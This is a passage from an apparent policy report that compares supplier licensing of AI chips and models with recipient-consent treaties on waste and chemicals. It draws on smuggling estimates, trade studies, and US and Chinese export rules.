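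Such a duty would be hard for the United States to accept if it covered every ground for refusal. China, for example, requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so an American official would be enforcing Chinese censorship against an American company. Courts might well block this on free-speech grounds. A 2010 federal law already prevents American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards.

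A shared list of hazards would limit the duty to grounds that governments had agreed on. A small regulator could also rely on the list's description of a danger instead of testing every product itself. For AI, the list would probably have to name harmful abilities or uses, since a list of products would go out of date within months.

Governments would agree most easily on the harm that led Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok, because few defend sexual images made without consent. Agreement on DeepSeek would be harder, because if the parties decided by consensus, as they do under the Rotterdam Convention, China could keep data transfers to China off the list. Dependence on a foreign supplier, the main reason for refusing the H200, would hardly belong on a list of hazards. So a treaty would add most where a harm is widely recognised and the supplier's government has no strong reason to protect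 the product.

### What the cases leave open about small states

All of these governments have advantages that many others lack. Almost every technology company wants access to the Chinese and EU markets. Italy could draw on European privacy law. Taiwan, the smallest place in the table, has about 23 million people and restricted only the government's own use.

The reported cases are also subject to selection bias. A refusal tends to make the news when a government announces it and a well-known company has to respond. There may be no public record when a ministry in a small country writes to a developer and gets no answer, or drops a plan because a larger trading partner objects. The lack of reported failures is therefore weak evidence that small states can refuse AI on their own, though it does not show that they would fail.

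A state's ability to refuse AI also depends on how easily it can detect the harm. Malaysian officials could see what was wrong with Grok by looking at the pictures it produced. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong doses in one language is more like paraquat, the weedkiller that Malaysia's Pesticides Board was unable to study, because someone has to test it carefully before anyone knows there is a reason to refuse it.

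A better test would be a country of one or two million people, with no AI laboratory and little trade to bargain with, asking a foreign developer to withdraw a product whose danger was not obvious. If the developer complied, the sceptic's case would be much stronger. If the developer ignored the request and its own government did nothing, that would be a good reason to want a treaty.

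## How well each kind of control holds in practice

A state may have the right to refuse a transfer and still fail to stop it. Researchers studying US chip licensing have tried to count the chips that reached China illegally, while economists studying the consent treaties have mostly compared trade before and after countries joined.

### Chips that reached China against US rules

Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts estimate the total from the cases that have come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers collected press reports of individual deals and found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three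 Chinese online marketplaces. They then produced the range by running a model many times with different assumptions about the smugglers and the size of their orders.

In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a newer estimate, *Diversion and resale*, which also covers 2025. It counts chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, because smugglers moved to more powerful chips over time. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

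Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. Its researchers first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, and got about 700,000.

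The first method depends heavily on a guess about the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI put this at between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 300,000 at 50 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

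Epoch AI also compared its result with the CNAS figure and with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

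The estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the CNAS model. If the original news reports exaggerated the trade, all three estimates are probably too high.

Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but two countries' customs records often differ for innocent reasons. For example, one country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from. Also, not every server contains restricted chips.

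C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the traffic because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its records are good evidence that diversion happens, but they cover far too little of the trade to show which of the larger estimates is right.

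None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports. BIS did not treat renting chips as an export at the time, so the engineers may not have needed a licence. Even a complete count of smuggled chips would have left out the ones they planned to use.

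### Megaspeed and other investigations

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's count. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth arrived, but they appear to believe that most of the servers did. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of them. No court had ruled on these allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate.

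The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it catalogued the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. At the low end, Epoch AI assumes that none of them reached China.

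Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the location of its chips, because Chinese-owned companies have needed a US licence for such purchases since October 2023. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China but describes the ownership structure as opaque.

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. BIS agents then carried out an inspection in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

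In November 2026, senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials. The investigation began only after most of a year's imports, and probably more, had left American control.

BIS has limited means to investigate earlier. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million. The bureau also depends on foreign officials. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the US government had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). He had set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

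### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

Smugglers get chips past the controls, but China would presumably have bought many more chips without the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 9 per cent of the world total. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A buyer with a fixed budget who pays double gets half as many chips, so controls can reduce China's supply even when smuggling succeeds.

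Chinese developers have been willing to pay because their domestic supply was poor. CNAS found 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 with known training hardware, and only two of them had used Chinese chips. In 2024, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. Most of the Nvidia chips were weaker versions designed to stay within the US limits.

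There is also some evidence that the controls encouraged China to make its own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have the capacity to process 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all this capacity for Huawei, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024, and a shortage could keep output well below that level.

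It is hard to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and the United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019. Beijing has also turned away H200s that Washington was willing to license, so its own policy now creates demand for Chinese chips.

In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls can argue that Chinese companies would have caught up if they could buy freely, while critics can argue that four years of controls have produced only a short lead. Researchers cannot settle the question because they cannot observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Comparing China with another country would not help much, because few others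 have similar engineers, money and ambitions.

### Trade in waste before and after Basel

Economists can better estimate how the consent treaties affect trade, because more than a hundred countries joined them at different times. They usually begin with a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language. They then check whether trade fell below the prediction after one or both countries joined.

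*Waste of Effort?* (Kellenberg and Levinson, 2013) applied this method to waste shipments among 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. It examined the Basel Convention and, separately, its amendment against exporting hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries. At first the convention seemed to work, since waste exports were about a third lower when the exporting country had joined.

But a country may join because its waste trade is already falling, or because it expects a flood of imports. Kellenberg and Levinson therefore tracked waste shipments between each pair of countries over time. To judge the effect of Germany ratifying the amendment, for example, they looked at how its shipments to Ghana changed, after accounting for anything that affected all of Germany's waste exports or all of Ghana's waste imports in a given year. With these adjustments, they found no significant reduction from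 either the convention or the amendment. They also found no sign that exporters were sending waste to poorer countries through third countries.

Kellenberg and Levinson found one exception when they narrowed their data from 60 types of waste to the 20 that most clearly counted as hazardous. Shipments of these wastes from richer countries were 44 per cent lower after a poorer importing country had ratified the amendment. They read this as a country protecting itself, which it could have done without a treaty. The result could also be due to chance, because it was one significant result among many tests.

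Several features of the study could hide a real effect. Customs codes describe products, not hazards, so a crushed car counts as waste whether or not someone has drained its oil. The data matched countries' official reports under the Basel Convention only loosely. Most countries that traded waste had joined the convention, which left few non-members for comparison. The amendment did not take effect as international law until 2019, so the study could test only what countries did after ratifying it early.

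The United States has not joined Basel, but *Regulatory Impacts on US Hazardous Waste Exports* (Ji, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that domestic law still requires American companies to get written consent from the receiving country. Comparing members with non-members understates the effect of consent if some non-members already require it. Ji and colleagues think Basel has had relatively little effect on US exports and that California's waste laws have had more. They base this on trends from 2002 to 2023 and do not test one cause against another.

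### Trade in chemicals

*Are International Environmental Policies Effective?* (Núñez-Rocha and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2018) reports more encouraging results for chemicals. It covers 88 countries from 1995 to 2012 and analyses each product separately, so a rise in one chemical could not hide a fall in another. After an OECD country ratified the Rotterdam Convention, its exports of the listed chemicals to countries outside the OECD fell by about 7 per cent. When the model let the effect vary by year, the estimated reductions were larger in later years, reaching about 38 per cent in 2011.

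Ratification by the importing country made no measurable difference to trade on average. This gives some support to the argument that recipients need the supplier's help to enforce a refusal. But among African countries, trade fell when either side ratified, and among Asian countries, neither side's ratification had a significant effect.

They also examined the Stockholm Convention, which requires its members to end or restrict the production and use of certain long-lasting pollutants. Exports of these chemicals from OECD countries to non-OECD countries fell by about 16 per cent once the importing country had ratified the treaty. This drop was larger than the average for Rotterdam, as one might expect since Stockholm works mainly through bans, but it was no longer statistically significant when the economists added all the chemicals together.

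As a check, they pretended that countries had ratified the Rotterdam Convention earlier than they did. If ratification caused the decline, there should have been no decline at the false dates, but they found a weak one three years before ratification. They suggest that companies were preparing for the treaty. Countries may also have tended to join when their trade in these chemicals was already shrinking.

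A fall in trade is an imperfect measure of how well consent works. Selin (2023) points out in *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties* that reducing trade is not an explicit goal of the Rotterdam Convention. If Kenya studies an insecticide and decides to keep importing it, the treaty has worked even though trade has not changed. The more direct test is whether exporters respect a country's refusal to import a chemical.

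*Continuing large-scale global trade and illegal trade of highly hazardous chemicals* (Zou et al., 2023) examined 66,156 trade records for 46 chemicals on the Rotterdam list. It counted a shipment as illegal if it passed between two treaty members after the importer had refused consent. At least 64.5 million tonnes were traded between 2004 and 2019, and at least 25.7 million tonnes of that, or 40 per cent, were illegal by this definition.

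This is a poor record, but the figure may be too high. When the exporter and the importer reported different quantities, Zou and colleagues used the larger one. Trade records also do not show how buyers used a chemical, and a country may refuse it as a pesticide while still allowing factories to use it. Ethylene dichloride, which accounts for much of the growth in the trade, is on the treaty's list as a pesticide, but manufacturers use it mainly to make PVC plastic. Any lawful industrial shipments that the study counted as refused pesticides would inflate the total. Smuggled and mislabelled chemicals do not appear in the records, and their absence would make the total too low.

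Zou and colleagues also concluded that the treaty had helped with more than 70 per cent of the chemicals, because trade in them declined. Selin cautions that other changes, such as stricter standards set by private food buyers, may explain part of the decline. The treaty also had few procedures for dealing with violations during the period Zou and colleagues studied. It has had a committee to monitor compliance only since 2020, according to *Global regulations disregarded*, from the Swiss research institute Empa.

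### Plastic waste since 2018

China banned imports of plastic waste in 2018, and from 2021 members of the Basel Convention had to obtain consent before exporting mixed or contaminated plastic. *The Impact of China's Waste Import Ban and Basel Convention Amendments* (Zaharieva and Hu, 2025) compares the national ban with the consent rule, using trade between pairs of countries from 2016 to 2023. After the ban, exports to China and Hong Kong dropped immediately and stayed low. The Basel rule had only a limited further effect on volume.

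China had been the largest buyer of the plastic and closed its market by its own decision, which is further evidence that a powerful recipient can enforce a refusal without a treaty. But much of the plastic went elsewhere, including to Southeast Asia. One country's successful refusal can therefore create problems for its neighbours, which is an argument for handling refusals collectively.

The Basel rule may have changed the destination of the waste more than the amount. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits*, a study of 21 countries, found that trade among selected EU and OECD members rose from 59 to 71 per cent of the total after the rule took effect. The study compares 2019 and 2020 with 2021 and 2022 but has no comparison group of countries unaffected by the rule, so the pandemic and the continuing effects of China's ban could account for some of the change.

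### The case that neither state can decide for long

Some critics would say that supplier licensing and recipient consent suit physical goods better than AI. Waste has to be shipped, but once a developer publishes a model's weights on a website, the supplier state has no later shipment to license and the recipient state has no container to open. If a supplier refuses to sell chips, the buyer can rent them in another country, and if every friendly supplier refuses, a rival may offer its own. A Chinese company could train a model on chips in a third country and publish the weights, and a Kenyan firm could run the model on Huawei hardware, all without approval from Washington or Nairobi.

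The amount of computing power for hire makes this more plausible. An analysis reposted online, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025. That is nearly fourteen times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, but it counts the chips available to rent, not those Chinese companies have rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. The US rule of November 2026 on large rentals addresses part of this gap, but it is too new for its effect to have been measured.

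Defenders of control reply that the strongest models still need a great many chips, which are hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ training operations in 100 days. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 11,700 chips

Real training runs fall well short of the peak. At 40 per cent of it, the developer would need about 29,000 chips, which would draw some 20 megawatts before cooling. Someone has to sell those chips, put up a building and connect it to the grid. Leading projects also keep growing in scale. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times the median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

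This reply is convincing about training, but less so about using a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them, which fit in a single server, can hold the model. Serving millions of people takes thousands more, but a criminal group doesn't need that many to get help with a cyberattack. Once a developer has published a model that can give such help, neither export licensing nor recipient consent offers much protection against a small group of users. Chip controls can still limit what a government or a large company does with the model, and they may delay the next model.

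Large stocks of chips also go unnoticed unless someone checks on them. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites would be more than enough for the training run above. If they did reach one buyer in China, a project of that size could have gone ahead without any regulator knowing where its chips were.

### Where each control breaks down

Licensing is most likely to fail after delivery. BIS can check who is buying 1,000 H200s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, but it has no officials on site two years later. CNAS proposes software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and suggests that BIS make regular proof a condition of some licences. These proofs would resemble the reports that the Basel Convention requires from recycling plants, except that the owner would have to keep providing them for as long as the control lasted. Proof of location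 would not show who was renting the chip.

Consent is most likely to fail at the border, because Kenya can refuse a chemical only if it knows what is in the drum. CSIS's *The Basel Convention* describes traders who label waste as recyclable or mix hazardous material into a legitimate load, and notes that members regulate waste very differently. A company could likewise offer a refused AI model under another name, and a small regulator might be unable to tell which model the service was using.

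In both systems, the state that decides often depends on the other state to enforce its decision. The evidence on enforcement therefore somewhat supports involving both states, even where only one has a veto.

The smuggling and chemical trade figures do not show which model holds better, because they measure different things. The third of China's computing power that may have been smuggled is an estimate based on transactions that people tried to hide. The 40 per cent of chemical trade that went ahead despite a refusal is a share of the trade that companies reported to customs, often openly. The presence of refused chemicals in official records suggests that governments were not checking their own lists, which is much easier to fix than smuggling.

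The goods also differ. A single server of advanced chips can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and China's powerful government wants such chips. Few governments try as hard to get a banned pesticide. If the Rotterdam procedure covered AI chips, it would face the same smugglers that US licensing faces now. The US record might look much better if the country licensed only pesticides.

A fair comparison would require knowing, for each system, how many of the transfers that a state refused went ahead anyway. Chip researchers can estimate the number that went ahead, but they do not know how many sales the controls prevented. Zou and colleagues counted the refused chemicals that were traded, but companies that obeyed a refusal left no record of the shipments they never made.

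## Why AI governance has so far left the decision to suppliers

Governments know that chips go missing after delivery, yet none appears to have proposed a treaty giving recipient states the right to consent to AI imports. Several explanations are plausible. A few countries make the chips and the strongest models, and these suppliers already had licensing laws, whereas a consent treaty would take years to negotiate. Officials worry more about rivals misusing AI than about AI harming its buyers. Most recipients want more AI, and governments have no agreed list of hazardous systems.

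All of this is true to some degree, so looking at AI alone cannot show which conditions matter. Comparing older technologies can help identify them. If a condition explains supplier control, it should have held for nuclear and military goods, which suppliers license, but not for pesticides, waste and modified organisms, for which governments created rules requiring the recipient's consent.

| Technology, and when the main rules were made | Few supplier countries | Main fear | Most recipients wanted more | Agreed description of what is dangerous | Who decides |
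|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear goods, 1970s | Yes | Misuse | Yes | List | Supplier |
| Hazardous waste, 1989 | Partly | Harm where it arrives | No | Broad categories | Recipient, with a check by the supplier |
| Arms and dual-use goods, 1996 | Partly | Misuse | Yes | Lists | Supplier |
| Pesticides, 1998 | Partly | Harm where they arrive | Mixed | List | Recipient |
| Modified organisms, 2000 | Yes | Harm where they arrive | Mixed | One broad category | Recipient |
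| AI, 2026 | Yes for chips, less so for models | Misuse | Yes | National thresholds only | Supplier |

Only the fear and demand columns correlate with who decides. Six cases are too few to prove much, and several entries are rough judgements, but the comparison counts against some of the explanations.

### Few countries make the chips and the strongest models

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC needs, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors in 2019. New factories elsewhere have since begun to reduce that share.

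The supply of models is less concentrated. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says US chip controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese companies are narrowing the gap. Among models that anyone can download, China leads on at least one measure. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

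Concentration of supply helps explain why Washington still licenses chips after giving up its control on model weights, but not why recipients have no veto. In 1999 the United States, Argentina and Canada grew almost all of the world's genetically modified crops. They joined three other exporting countries in negotiating against strict import rules and won looser treatment for grain, but importers still got a right of consent for seed. Supplier control also does not depend on having few suppliers, since Wassenaar members license many goods that dozens of countries can make.

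### A danger framed as misuse

RUSI describes the American approach to AI access as *securitisation*, a term from security studies for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a few officials can settle it outside ordinary politics. It points out that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the United States gave its own institute a national security focus.

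Companies had described the danger in similar terms well before governments licensed chips. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, its policy director, Jack Clark, warned that the technology could eventually be used for disinformation or propaganda. The worry, as with nuclear technology, was that users might harm other people. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

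This explanation fits every case in the table. It also fits drugs and firearms, where governments feared both local harm and diversion and required approval from the supplier and recipient states.

The choice of agency may also partly explain why officials describe AI as a security danger. An official who wants to control AI through the US Bureau of Industry and Security has to describe the danger as one to national security or foreign policy. A health ministry with the same powers might have talked more about AI recommending wrong doses of medicine.

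Governments recognise that AI can hurt its users, but they have dealt with this through domestic law, as Italy did with DeepSeek and Indonesia did with Grok. Unlike many countries that imported pesticides in the 1980s, they did not need foreign help.

### Existing law and the speed of treaties

Licensing is quick. Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving the commerce secretary's letter in June 2026, whereas the Rotterdam Convention took effect fifteen years after governments adopted its voluntary predecessor.

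But this compares one government acting alone with many governments negotiating. Recipients can also act quickly on their own. For example, Indonesia blocked Grok within days of the scandal. Suppliers are slow when they need one another's agreement, as the Wassenaar members have found since 2022. The step that takes years is getting one state to enforce another's decision, whether the supplier or the recipient made it.

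Even treaties need not take very long. Governments adopted the Basel Convention less than a year after Nigeria discovered the waste at Koko, although talks had already begun. They adopted the Cartagena Protocol less than four years after farmers started planting modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Slow negotiation could explain why no AI consent treaty is in force, but not why no government has started negotiating one.

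Supplier states could also have used licensing law for hazardous chemicals. In January 1981, President Carter signed an order that would have let officials require export licences for a small number of extremely hazardous substances. President Reagan, whose administration did not want to use the law that way, revoked the order the next month. Existing law therefore explains how the United States could control AI so quickly once it had decided to, but does little to explain why it wanted to.

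### Buyers who want more

By 1985, more than a dozen developing countries had asked for prior informed consent (PIC). No comparable group has asked for it in AI, where most recipient governments complain about being refused the technology.

After the commerce secretary lifted the June controls, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". He was asking for a say in the supplier's decision about who gets the technology, which a right to refuse the technology would not have provided.

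Nuclear importers wanted reactors, so they negotiated a similar bargain to get access to the technology. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Demand is only part of the explanation, because hospitals want morphine and governments still insist on approving its import. A country can want a product and also want to control it, if it sees a danger at home. Strong demand probably makes governments reluctant to ask for that control. A minister trying to obtain 50,000 chips has little reason to start an argument about the right to refuse them, and may worry that the supplier will send them elsewhere.

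Governments that dislike depending on a supplier can also look for another. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments plan to work with American technology where they can and "build around what we can't". RUSI lists regional models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, and says Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers. A government can pursue these options without waiting for a treaty, though they do not provide the same quality or independence.

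### No agreed list of hazards

The Rotterdam Convention started with a list of 27 chemicals, and nobody has an equivalent for AI.

Consent treaties can work without such a list. Under the Cartagena Protocol, importing countries judge new organisms case by case. The Basel Convention began with broad categories of waste, and its members added detailed lists only in 1998, nine years after adopting it.

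Governments have also defined AI for their own purposes. American and EU rules have set thresholds by the number of operations used in training, and China has proposed one based on the number of parameters. These thresholds pick out large models that might give an attacker new abilities. A small medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Swahili would fall below all of them. The missing list is therefore better seen as a result of what governments fear than as a separate reason for leaving recipients out.

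### China's controls on its own AI

The pattern extends beyond the United States. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. They relied on existing trade law, much as BIS did in 2022. A commerce ministry spokesperson said officials had revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001.

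The draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the technologies, including AI that generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. The draft would restrict exports of the other 26, including AI that helps find software flaws.

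China would also restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fit in the memory of 15 H200s. A parameter limit is easy to check, but it measures size rather than ability, so a developer could stay below it by training a smaller model for longer.

The spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry would treat the various ways of supplying a restricted model abroad as follows.

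| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, website or app | Not a technology export |
| A light version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Installation on servers abroad | Controlled as a technology export |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Future publication as open source | Automatic licence available |
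| Already published | Outside the controls |

Under China's proposed control on model weights, a Kenyan patient could keep using a chatbot that runs in Beijing, but a hospital in Nairobi would need a Chinese licence to run a copy of a restricted model on its own server. The American order of June 2026 did nearly the reverse, treating use alone as an export. BIS repealed its own unenforced control on weights in November, a month after China proposed its control.

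China's draft is lenient towards open publication, which spreads a model furthest and which no government can reverse. The spokesperson said the government wants to encourage open-source development. Beijing may also value the influence its open models have gained abroad.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, pending the final rules. They must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The notice does not require them to obtain the receiving government's agreement. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them for use abroad, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

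Beijing had considered going further than the October draft, which does not restrict online access. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. China has also used investment law to keep AI in the country. An introduction to a Chinese policy document, *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes how officials blocked a foreign purchase of the AI agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo it.

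China's stated reasons are close to the American ones. The spokesperson warned that malicious actors outside government could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Analysts quoted by Global Times also cited China's shift from depending on imported technology to exporting its own. The Chinese government kept H200s out as a recipient and has now begun to license models as a supplier, relying on its own law both times.

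China is only partly independent evidence of the pattern, because the spokesperson said it had drawn on international practice and that all major economies had such controls. China may be copying the United States or preparing to bargain with it. Other suppliers are also tightening their rules, and a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government lists stricter Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment in August 2026. But neither copying nor bargaining would explain why suppliers with such different politics all leave the recipient government out of the decision. A better explanation is that suppliers share a fear of misuse and recipients mostly want access.

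### International texts on AI

The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must address the risks from private companies. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. These duties all concern what a state does within its own jurisdiction. A party that bans a use at home gains no right to have other parties stop their companies from supplying AI for that use. The treaty also lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

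The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual intergovernmental dialogue in August 2025. Neither body can stop a transfer, and the panel assesses evidence without issuing binding recommendations. In the long run, the panel's assessments could still support consent by giving small countries the kind of shared hazard information that the Rotterdam committee provides for chemicals.

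Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
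- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Of the proposal's aims, disclosure comes closest to recipient consent, because a government has to know about a hazard before it can sensibly refuse a product. But the proposal would not require a developer to wait for an answer after notifying a government. Keeping AI away from bad actors is the usual purpose of export licensing. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That might help a small regulator more than a formal veto would, if the institute tested products for the dangers that regulator cared about.

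China is building an organisation of its own. According to a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization was signed in Shanghai in July 2026. China's commerce ministry has promised to make technology exports easier for cooperation among the organisation's members, for example on building their AI capacity. Members that want Chinese models may find this valuable, but it is a concession by the supplier and China could withdraw it.

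Neither the Council of Europe treaty, the UN bodies nor the British proposal gives a recipient state a veto over transfers.

### What could make recipient consent more likely

Any forecast here is an inference from how earlier treaties came about. Those treaties suggest recipients would press for consent if they came to see AI as something foreign companies do to them, rather than mainly as something they lack.

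A serious accident abroad could have that effect. Suppose a foreign company's medical model recommended dangerous doses in several African countries, and documents showed the company had known the model performed badly in local languages. This would resemble the pesticide trade of the 1980s. Governments would have a strong reason to demand both test results before a product arrived and help keeping it out.

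An accident need not lead governments to require recipients' consent, however. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. It required states to warn others of radiation that might cross their borders, but gave neighbours no veto over reactors. Governments could likewise respond to an AI accident by requiring only faster reporting.

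The effect of AI incidents on the case for supplier control would depend largely on who caused the harm. Shortly before Burnham proposed the compact, attackers hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools, and his government reviewed its cyber defences and promised to strengthen the law on them. A right to refuse imports would have been of little use against attackers who could run their tools anywhere, so more such attacks would probably strengthen the case for supplier control.

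Pressure to accept unwanted systems might be a stronger reason for a treaty. If a supplier made a loan or trade deal depend on installing its model in schools or tax offices, a dependent government might find it hard to refuse alone. A treaty would let it point to a common procedure and other countries in the same position. There is no clear public case of this yet, and the bundled offers of the American AI Exports Program do not by themselves amount to coercion.

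Cheaper and more plentiful AI could also change what recipients ask for. While chips are scarce, a veto seems likely to leave recipients with fewer of them. If several suppliers were competing to sell to Kenya, its ministers could set conditions without fearing they would get nothing. But competition would also give them more bargaining power without a treaty, so it might reduce the need for one.

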